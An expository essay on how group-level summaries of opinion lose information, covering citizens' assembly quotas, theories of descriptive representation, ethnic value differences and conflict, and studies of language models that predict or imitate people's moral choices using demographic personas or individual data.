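Whether the loss matters depends on what someone wants to know. Group percentages are enough to work out how many people in a town approve. If 60% of A and 45% of B approve, and the town has 3,000 members of A and 1,000 of B, then 1,800 + 450 = 2,250 people approve, or 56% of the town. Knowing each person's view would not improve this figure. Pollsters use the same calculation to correct a sample that contains too few people from some group. Majority views would give the wrong figure, 75%, because they would count all 3,000 members of A as approving and no members of B.

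Predicting a person's view from their group can be hard even when the groups' majorities differ. If 60% of group A and 45% of group B approve of an action, a canvasser or software with only group labels to go on should guess that members of A approve and members of B do not. Those guesses would be right for 60% of A and 55% of B, or 57.5% of people overall if the groups are the same size. Guessing that everyone approves would be right for 52.5%.

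The best guesses about individuals show none of the variation within the group, because they are the same for every member. Guessing "approves" for a random 60% of A's members and "disapproves" for the rest would restore the spread. But only 52% of the guesses would then be right, compared with 60% if every guess were "approves", because the answers would be assigned without regard to each member's view.

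Averages are also a poor way to find minorities within a group. On a scale from 1 to 10, an average of 5.5 could come from a group whose members all chose 5 or 6, or from one where half chose 1 and half chose 10. The percentage who answer yes to a single question does show how large the minority is, but separate percentages for two questions don't show how many people hold both views. If 60% of group A accept abortion and 60% accept assisted dying, the share who accept both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

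Someone designing a compromise needs to know the spread of views most of all. Suppose that A and B are equally large and must agree on a time limit for abortion. Half of A want a limit of 4 weeks and the other half want 20, while everyone in B wants 12, so the average in both groups is 12 weeks. If people will accept only a limit within 4 weeks of the one they prefer, a 12-week limit would satisfy everyone in B but nobody in A, or half of the population. A limit of 8 weeks would satisfy B and the stricter half of A, and a limit of 16 weeks would satisfy B and the more lenient half, so either would be acceptable to 75% of people. Someone who knew only the averages would have no reason to choose either limit over 12 weeks.

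### Why panels have quotas

Some institutions want each group present when people discuss a question, even though they do not try to infer people's views from their groups. One example is a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, describe the Irish assembly of 99 citizens that spent five weekends on abortion. It recommended allowing abortion up to the twelfth week without requiring specific reasons, which was more liberal than observers had expected. In 2018, 67% of voters approved the constitutional change that made a new law possible.

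According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), organizers usually invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the panel at random from those who volunteer, using demographic quotas. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020) point out that only a fraction of those invited take part and that groups volunteer at different rates, which is part of why the quotas are necessary. Their selection method corrects for these differences so that everyone still has a nearly equal chance of joining the panel.

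Suppose members of A accept invitations twice as often as members of B. Two thirds of the volunteers will then come from A, and a panel drawn from them without quotas will have an expected approval of 55% instead of the true 52.5%. The error is small because A and B differ little, and it would be much larger for groups that disagree more. If A and B were instead Democrats and Republicans, with the views on abortion that Gallup's poll found, the panel's expected approval would be 54.7% instead of the true 45.5%, so a minority view would appear to be the majority view.

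The same error would remain however many volunteers took part. Giving each group its proper number of seats would remove it, provided that each group's volunteers resemble its other members. If only the most lenient members of B volunteered, a quota would fill B's seats with unusually lenient people.

Quotas add much less when there is no such bias. A panel drawn entirely at random can contain too many people from one group by chance, and a quota prevents this. It removes the sampling variance that comes from differences between groups, but not the variance that comes from differences within them. A panel of *k* people with proportional quotas is therefore about as accurate as a random panel of *k* / (1 − between-group share) people, as long as the population is much larger than the panel.

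| Groups with quotas | Between-group share | Random panel as accurate as a panel of 100 with quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B in the example | 2.3% | 102 |
| Women and men on abortion | 3% | 103 |
| Any groups with a 5% share | 5% | 105 |
| Democrats and Republicans on abortion | 30% | 143 |

Benadè and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 90% of women and 10% of men hold an opinion. A panel of 10 women and 10 men, drawn from a population of 1,000, would represent that opinion about as accurately as 54 people drawn without quotas.

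They also tested the method on attitudes from the General Social Survey in 2014 and 2016, treating the respondents as a population from which to choose a panel of 50. Most of the random ways they divided people into categories improved accuracy by about as much as adding one seat. None reduced accuracy much, since every panel was at least as accurate as a randomly chosen panel of 49.7 seats would be.

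More carefully chosen categories did better. One of the researchers divided the respondents into many small categories by hand, using their demographics and their answers to five attitude questions, without knowing which other attitudes the team would use to test the result. In the 2016 data, differences between his categories accounted for about 15% of the variance in views on whether the government should reduce income inequality, but only about 4% of the variance in views on spending for parks. Some of this would have arisen by chance, because any division into dozens of small categories produces some differences.

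A recent British study is less encouraging about quotas as a way of balancing opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, surveyed 1,151 people and drew 250 panels of 40 from them under each of several sets of quotas. They then compared the panels' levels of worry about climate change with those of the full sample. The table gives the average number of panel members who would have to be replaced for a panel to match the sample.

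| Quotas | Seats out of 40 with the wrong level of climate concern |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic characteristics | 3.8 |
| The same seven and party | 3.6 |
| The same seven, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

The tiny effect of the party quota is consistent with the moderate association between party and climate concern. An association of 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that differences between parties account for about 7% of the variance in concern. Removing that 7% shrinks the typical error by only about 3.5%, close to what the researchers found.

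Kalayci and colleagues conclude that organizers who want a panel balanced on some opinion should set quotas for that opinion directly. This advice is reasonable for a panel on climate change, where the relevant opinion is obvious and easy to ask about, but it is harder to follow when a panel will discuss many subjects or when people have yet to form a view. The researchers also drew their panels from people who had all answered the same survey, so they did not test whether quotas correct for unequal willingness to take part.

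Quotas can also guarantee that a group has at least one member on a panel. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) mentions the objection that a purely random panel may leave out some demographic groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a 13% chance of having no member on a random panel of 40.

No panel can include every combination of characteristics. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) notes that six characteristics with three categories each produce 729 combinations, far more than the number of seats. Separate quotas for each characteristic can still leave combinations out. A panel of 20 young women and 20 old men meets quotas of half women and half young people, but it has no young men or old women.

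A quota differs from group-level representation in the sense used so far because it can preserve most of the disagreement within a group. If 50 randomly chosen members of A fill A's seats, about 30 will approve of the act and about 20 will not. That disagreement would disappear if A instead sent one delegate with 50 votes to express the majority view.

### Representing experience and standing

The calculation that a panel of 100 is worth only 105 assumes that the purpose of including groups is to reproduce the distribution of opinions. The political theorists Jane Mansbridge, Anne Phillips and Iris Marion Young gave other reasons for including groups. All three defended some form of descriptive representation, in which representatives share characteristics or experiences with the people they represent.

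In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Phillips distinguishes between having one's ideas represented and being present oneself. If parties have already set out their positions on every important issue, voters can choose among the ideas, and it matters less who puts them forward. But some groups have had so little part in politics that no party has taken up their concerns, and voters can't choose a position that no one offers. Phillips also argues from justice. If men hold nearly all the seats in a parliament, something is probably keeping women out, and this is unfair no matter how much or how little women's votes would differ from men's.

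In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Mansbridge answers with a contingent "yes". She thinks descriptive representation, in which members of a group represent it, has drawbacks that its benefits outweigh only in certain conditions. One such condition is mistrust between the group and those in power, which makes it hard for them to communicate. Another is that the group's interests on some issues are not yet clear, so a representative has to work out a response as those issues arise. Descriptive representation can also help when people have doubted a group's ability to govern, or when past discrimination makes its members see the government as illegitimate.

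One of her examples is Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the United States Senate in 1993. The Senate was about to renew a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Few senators had thought much about it, and it had played no part in anyone's election campaign. After Moseley Braun spoke about what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, the Senate reversed an earlier vote and rejected the renewal. An opinion survey beforehand would have been little use, because most people had no opinion on the patent.

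In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young distinguishes a group's perspective from its members' interests and opinions. A perspective is what people come to know and notice because of their position in society. It gives people the questions they start with when they think about an issue, but does not determine their answers. Her example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose writers disagreed about many political questions but discussed events from a similar starting point.

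Critics say such arguments are essentialist, meaning that they assume all members of a group share an essential identity that outsiders lack. In *Inessential Woman* (1988), the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman argued that general claims about women often treat white, middle-class women as the standard case and ignore the rest. If the few women in a parliament were all white and middle-class, other women might be no better represented than before, while people believed the problem was solved.

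The three theorists answered the charge differently. Mansbridge replies that her reasons for descriptive representation depend on historical conditions, such as mistrust, rather than on anything in the nature of women or Black people, so the case for it can lapse when those conditions change. She also argues for including several members of a group, so that others can see how much its members disagree. Phillips accepts that a woman in parliament may not speak for women's concerns at all, but she thinks having more women there makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will. For Young, a group consists of people in a similar position in relation to others, and they need not share any inner trait.

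A small between-group share of the variation is not evidence against these arguments, because it measures only differences in verdicts. Two women might reach opposite conclusions about abortion while both giving weight to risks of pregnancy that a panel of men would overlook. But defenders of the argument from perspective still need evidence that members of a group notice things that outsiders miss. Surveys that record only verdicts can't provide that evidence, though recordings of what panel members raise in discussion might.

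Arguments from experience are easier to challenge when someone uses them to give a group a single vote. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights policy for women. To use a veto, a group has to decide what it wants. American women are divided on abortion, so whichever way they used their veto, a large minority of them would object. The idea of perspectives in Young's later book avoids this problem, because women with different opinions can express the same perspective.

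Including several members of a group, as Mansbridge suggests, makes it more likely that both sides of a disagreement are represented. If a group divides 60 to 40 on a question, one representative can hold only one of the two views. Three members chosen at random have a 72% chance of including both, and five have a 91% chance. If the minority is only 20%, five randomly chosen members include both views 67% of the time. If the group elects its representatives by majority vote, however, all five may come from the majority.

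People seem to value shared views in a representative more than shared characteristics, but care about both. Kalayci and colleagues asked British respondents which of two imaginary people would better represent them in an assembly. For an assembly on general matters, differing from the respondent in party reduced a candidate's chances more than differing in any demographic characteristic. The rule that respondents always choose the candidate from their own party predicted 63% of their choices. A model that also included characteristics such as age, sex and region predicted 73%, so these had some influence of their own.

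Women also seemed to care more than men about having a representative of their own sex. A difference in sex lowered a candidate's chances by 12 percentage points among women and by 5 among men. A difference in age mattered most to people aged 16 to 29, lowering a candidate's chances by 21 points. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, but the pattern would fit the idea that presence matters more to people who are used to seeing others in charge.

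Some respondents objected to the exercise. One cared only about shared views and complained that matching people by background means "you end up stereotyping". Another thought ethnicity, sex and disability should not count in choosing a personal representative, but still wanted people from these groups to be included. These two views are consistent, since a person can want an assembly to contain many kinds of people without wanting their own representative to be like them in these ways.

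### Ethnic differences and civil conflict

Small differences in opinion between groups may also have large political consequences. Desmet and colleagues found more civil conflict in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their values, even though differences between groups made up, on average, only 1.2% of the variation in values.

Researchers compared three possible sources of hostility. People might resent anyone who disagrees with them, anyone from another ethnic group, or members of other groups only to the extent that those groups hold different values. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated how often two people from the same country give different answers to a survey question. The average was 53%, with a range from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. To measure ethnic diversity, they used the chance that two people belong to different ethnic groups. The two measures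 had a correlation of −0.03, so ethnically diverse countries did not tend to have more disagreement about values. The American Economic Association's *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (2017) contrasts Egypt, which has many ethnic groups but relatively uniform values, with Germany, which has few ethnic groups but relatively varied values.

For the third source, Desmet and colleagues assumed that people feel hostility when their answer is more common in their ethnic group than in the country as a whole. In group B, 55% oppose the act, compared with 47.5% of the whole population, so the relative difference for an opponent in B is (55 − 47.5)/47.5, or 0.16. In group A, only 40% oppose it, so the value for an opponent there is −0.16. The average over everyone, including supporters, is 0.023, the same as the between-group share of 2.3%. The two are always equal for yes/no questions.

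The negative values show that opponents of the act in A, who make up 40% of the group, would find more people who agree with them outside the group than inside it. A majority summary conceals this. These opponents have little reason to side with their group in a dispute over the act.

The researchers then related all three measures to civil wars between 1945 and 1999, adjusting for income, geography, earlier conflict and other country characteristics. Ethnic diversity by itself had no significant association with conflict, and countries with more disagreement about values had somewhat less of it. But where the between-group share was one standard deviation higher, the probability of civil war in a given year was about 16% higher (roughly 16% instead of 14%). Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016) put the figure at 17% in *Breakdowns of social consensus*. In the version published in 2017,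 Desmet and colleagues report that countries with a higher between-group share also do worse at providing public goods.

War may itself have driven the values of ethnic groups apart, since the surveys took place between 1981 and 2008, after many of the wars had begun. The researchers tried to reduce this problem in several ways. With a closely related measure of overlap, the increase in the probability of war was 15% in the main analysis. It was 10% with only the questions on which the amount of disagreement had stayed stable, and 13% with only conflicts after 1970 and respondents born before 1950, whose values had probably formed by then. These checks make it less likely that war explains the whole association, but adults can still change their values during a war.

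The study does not explain how such small differences could contribute to violence. Leaders may speak for the majority in their group and ignore its minority. Two groups as similar as A and B would then confront each other as supporters and opponents, even though people disagree almost as often within each group as between the two. Alternatively, the conflict may arise because one group has excluded another from schools or political power, and values may also differ more where this has happened. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations because they recorded what members of each group thought, but not what their leaders said on their behalf.

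## Group labels in models that predict or imitate people's moral choices

Some computer models predict people's moral choices, and others are meant to make such choices on people's behalf. A researcher building either kind can treat a whole group as one person or fit a separate model to each individual. The researcher can also tell a language model (a program like the one behind ChatGPT that learns patterns from huge amounts of text) to answer as someone with a given age, sex or religion.

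### One voter per country

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) compare rules for deciding which options a society should accept when its members disagree. They tested the rules on five sets of voters, including one they made from Moral Machine answers.

They pooled each country's answers and fitted a single list of 24 weights to them, showing how strongly that country's visitors favored each feature of an outcome. They dropped countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and countries whose weights reproduced less than half of their visitors' answers. In each simulated election, the remaining 137 countries voted on 100 randomly generated policies for a self-driving car. In half of the elections, each country approved the 20, 30 or 40 policies that best fitted its weights. In the other half, it approved any policy that matched its choice in most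 of the dilemmas where its preference was strong.

All 60 elections had at least one policy that every country approved. Dong and colleagues also ran 60 elections with 301 individual survey respondents, who judged 100 possible recipients of a donated kidney. No recipient had unanimous approval, although the rule let a typical respondent approve about half of them. The subjects differ, so the two sets of elections aren't directly comparable, but pooling people by country probably explains some of the contrast. If 75% of people in every country favored a policy and each country voted with its majority, the countries would approve it unanimously even though a quarter of the people disagreed.

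This matters for a study of voting rules that protect minorities. Suppose all countries are the same size and 30% of the world's people object to a policy. They would have about 41 of the 137 votes if they were everyone in 30% of the countries, but none if they were 30% of every country. The test by Dong and colleagues therefore can't show how their rules would treat minorities inside a country. This isn't an objection to the rules themselves, because the study uses the countries only as test data.

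### One model per person

An earlier project used the same website's data without pooling people first. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a way for a self-driving car to follow the public's preferences when a crash is unavoidable. It has four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate each person's weights for the features of an outcome. If β is the list of weights, the probability that the person prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(β · (*x* − *z*)). The expression in brackets is the difference between the outcomes on each feature, and Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given value.
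3. Average everyone's weights into one list.
4. In an emergency, choose the outcome that scores highest on the average weights.

They applied this to 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, with 23 features per outcome. The third step, averaging the models, saves time, since a car cannot run a million models in a split second. To check how much averaging changed the results, they compared it with a slower method that samples individual models and combines their rankings. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and in 95.1% with ten.

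Averaging can still overrule a majority. Suppose two voters give a weight of 0.3 to saving pedestrians instead of passengers, and a third gives it a weight of −1. The average is −0.13, so the car saves the passengers, although two of the three voters prefer to save the pedestrians. The comparison with the slower method would not reveal this, because that method also favors the passengers. It counts a voter with a 62% chance of choosing the pedestrians as 0.62 of a vote, so the pedestrians get only 1.4 votes out of three. Whether this is a fault depends on whether strong preferences should count for more.

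However, the individual models remain after the averaging, so anyone who has them can work out how many people a decision would go against. This is impossible when each country is represented by a single voter.

### A language model told who to be

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. It doesn't require answers from the people being imitated. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 10,000 crash dilemmas, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, all of which are now dated.

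They used seven pairs of personas: older and younger, male and female, Eastern and Western, very religious and not religious, conservative and progressive, higher and lower income, and more and less educated. Each prompt began with a line such as "You are a conservative person". They used the models' choices to calculate the same nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues had calculated for human visitors. To compare two sets of AMCEs, they squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root.

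Among humans, this distance was largest between age groups and between the sexes, while conservatives and progressives made similar choices. Among the models' personas, politics made the largest difference. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, equivalent to a difference of 0.16 in the AMCE of each of the nine attributes, or about 8 percentage points in the choices. Much of this distance came from social status. The conservative persona favored characters of higher status and the progressive one favored those of lower status, which reversed GPT-4o's usual preference. No human group reversed any of the nine preferences.

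One possible reason is that models learn about conservatives and progressives from what people write about them. Americans think the two sides are much further apart morally than they are, and text that mentions someone's politics is often about a political dispute. Kim, Kwon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The personas also did little to make GPT-4o resemble the people they described. For each model, the table shows how far the model without a persona was from all human visitors, and how far its 14 personas were, on average, from the matching human groups.

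| Model | Distance with no persona | Average distance with a persona | Personas with a smaller distance than no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 | 6 of 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| Llama 2 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 7 of 14 |

GPT-4o's worst match was its progressive persona, which was 1.16 away from human progressives. That is more than twice the distance between its progressive and conservative personas, so most of the model's error was not about politics.

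The Llama 2 results deserve little weight. The model gave a clear answer to 93% of the dilemmas without a persona, but to only 7% when told to answer as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. GPT-4o gave clear answers to about 90% or more in every condition. All three models also received only one wording of the persona instruction, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues call for tests with other wordings.

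### Reproducing the answers of subgroups

A broader test asks models how a group's answers are distributed, instead of asking them to play one member. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, and tested 45 language models. A model's score on a question is

100 × (1 − the model's error / the error of guessing that all answers are equally common),

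where the error is the share of answers that would have to move to make the predicted distribution match the real one. If a group splits 70–30, guessing 50–50 is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 60–40 is off by 10 and scores 50. One that predicts 95–5 is off by 25 and scores −25. (In practice the error of the even guess is an average over each dataset.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, and ten models scored below zero. Models did better on ordinary opinion surveys than on choices such as those in the Moral Machine. Larger models tended to score higher, so current models may well do better than the ones tested.

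Hu and colleagues then compared scores for a whole population with scores for a subgroup on the same question. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups that differed in religiosity, 5.0 for political groups and 4.8 for religious denominations, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for the sexes. The questions came from five large surveys, not from the Moral Machine, and the researchers chose those on which groups differed most.

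The falls in accuracy don't show that the labels made the predictions worse. A model that did not use the labels and predicted the national distribution for every group would lose the most accuracy for the groups furthest from the national figure, which on many moral questions are religious and political groups, and hardly any for men and women. The measured falls follow the same order. To measure a label's effect, researchers would have to compare predictions for the same group with and without it.

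Developers first train a model to continue text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Hu and colleagues also found that this second stage improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. For a yes/no question, it stopped helping once the split was closer than roughly 76–24. Models may understate disagreement because they have been trained to find a single best answer.

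### Groups that look too uniform or too similar

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models misrepresented the groups and flattened them, making members of a group look more alike than they are. They add that prompting a model with an identity can essentialize people, by treating the identity as if it settled what they think. They attribute these problems to how developers train the models, and expect them to persist in newer versions if the training stays the same.

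A model that understates the variation within groups makes them look more different than they are, even if it gets both averages right. Suppose men and women differ by d = 0.3 on some judgment, so that their distributions overlap by 88%. If a model halved the spread within each sex but kept the gap between the averages, d would rise to 0.6 and the overlap would fall to 76%.

Models can also make the gap between groups too small. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, studied 14 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They gave each model eight of a survey respondent's earlier answers and asked it to predict others, with or without the respondent's demographic record. The questions came from a Pew survey on economic inequality and, for the eleven models that anyone can download, an international survey on national identity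 and citizenship.

Even with the correct record, the models understated the differences between groups. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious and ethnic groups.

Unlike the models in the survey study, the Moral Machine personas exaggerated political differences. This may be because real conservatives and progressives hardly differ over whom a car should spare, so almost any stereotype would exaggerate the gap. They differ a great deal over inequality, where a model can easily understate the gap. The models in the survey study were also given eight real answers, while the personas had only a label.

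Wang, Shan and Ku also tested where the models' group differences came from. In the prompt, they paired one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic record, so a Republican's answers might appear with the label "Democrat". They then sorted the predictions by the label and, separately, by the respondent's actual group. The differences followed the label more than the actual group.

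This weakens a common check on simulated survey panels, whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model could pass by basing its answers on the label "Republican" alone, regardless of what that particular person had said before.

### Labels against a person's own answers

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested directly whether labels add anything once a model has data on the individual. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or the safety of a conversation with an AI system. Of these, offensiveness is the closest to a moral judgment. They trained a version of Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs:

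- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an identification number for the rater
- the text, the number and the demographic facts

When the model was trained on other ratings by the same people, demographic facts improved its predictions on all five tasks. Each person's identification number improved them much more, because the model could use it to learn that person's rating habits. Adding demographic facts to the number made no substantial difference.

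The researchers then tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen. Adding demographic facts to the text gave a negligible gain, although they should have been most useful here, since the model had no other information to distinguish one rater from another.

The two results are consistent because the labels mainly improved predictions for raters with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model had learned how she rates texts rather than how women or people in their forties do.

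Modeling individuals also helps with explicitly moral material. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) predicted how 23 trained raters had labeled the moral foundations in 35,108 tweets. For each foundation, a rater could mark the tweet as expressing its virtue (such as care), its vice (such as harm) or neither. The researchers compared three versions of BERT, an older language model, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false labels.

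| What the model has for each rater | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it predicts the same label for everyone | 62.6 |
| A general tendency to use each of the three labels | 66.8 |
| A separate set of weights for features of the text | 72.8 |

Differences in how readily raters saw morality in a tweet account for 4.2 points of the improvement, and differences in how they reacted to particular content account for another 6.0. The improvement was largest for purity, at 16.6 points, and smallest for fairness, at 5.2.

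Ren and colleagues had no demographic data on the raters, so they could not compare models of individual raters with group labels. The raters were also identifying the morality in other people's tweets, which is not quite the same as judging right and wrong. Some raters had no tweets in common with others, so part of what looks like a personal style may reflect the topics each rater was given.

The survey study by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion as Orlikowski's. Adding a record with 15 demographic fields to eight of a person's earlier answers improved the prediction of individual answers only a little, even though eight answers are far fewer than most raters supplied in the other two studies.

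### When nothing else is known

A model often has no earlier answers from the person, and a group label is then better than no information. For some labels the gain is large. The table shows how often the best guess would be right, using the Gallup figures on abortion and Kim and Zilinsky's study of voting.

| Guess | Label | Right without the label | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a Democrat or Republican accepts abortion | Party | 54.5% | 77.5% |
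| Whether an adult accepts abortion | Sex | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Whether someone voted Democratic or Republican | Age, sex, race, education and income | About 54% | 63.9% |

(The first two rows assume groups of equal size, and the first leaves out independents.)

In the Moral Machine, knowing a visitor's demographic group can add nothing to the accuracy of a prediction about their choice. No demographic characteristic reversed a preference, so when the two outcomes of a dilemma differ in only one attribute, the best guess is the same for everyone. Knowing that a visitor is a woman, for example, changes only how confident the guess should be.

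Group labels also quickly become less informative than a person's own answers. If 20% of the variance in single Moral Machine answers reflects lasting differences between visitors, one answer to a relevant dilemma accounts for about eleven times as much of those differences as the visitor's sex does. Abortion is an exception, because political party alone accounts for about 30% of the variance in answers.

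These figures show how useful a label is to someone who knows the true percentages. A language model may not have learned those percentages, as the results for unseen raters suggest.

Labels may also improve a model's estimates for a population without giving it accurate information about individuals. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares personas with a baseline in which the model answers the same question without a persona, once for each survey respondent. A model that repeatedly gives its most likely answer will produce too little variety, and almost any mixture of personas could add some. Consistent with this, Wang, Shan and Ku found that in the eleven downloadable models, most of the improvement in population estimates remained when they replaced each respondent's record with a random census record or an invented persona, but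 comparisons between groups improved only with the respondent's own record.

### What individual profiles cost

Models of individuals need many answers from each person. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 choices from each Moral Machine visitor, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with 20 features and 20 voters, 30 choices per voter identified the group's true favorite among five options 74.6% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 88.2%. A related project on distributing donated food had a few dozen participants, many of whom answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. Few people would answer that many questions for every decision that affects them, although partial pooling reduces the number needed.

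Individual answers can also help identify someone. In the Pew data, Wang, Shan and Ku found that four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the two together singled out 90%. Someone who already knew those facts and opinions about a person could find that person's record and read the rest of it, though being unique in a survey file does not reveal a person's name.

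Replacing demographic labels with a person's own answers does not protect privacy, and a profile of someone's moral views is itself sensitive. Using both labels and answers increases the privacy risk and does little to improve predictions of individual answers. The trade-off between risk and accuracy is worst for religion and ethnic origin, because European data protection law treats them as especially sensitive and the models reproduced the attitudes of religious and ethnic groups least faithfully, even with the correct record in the prompt.
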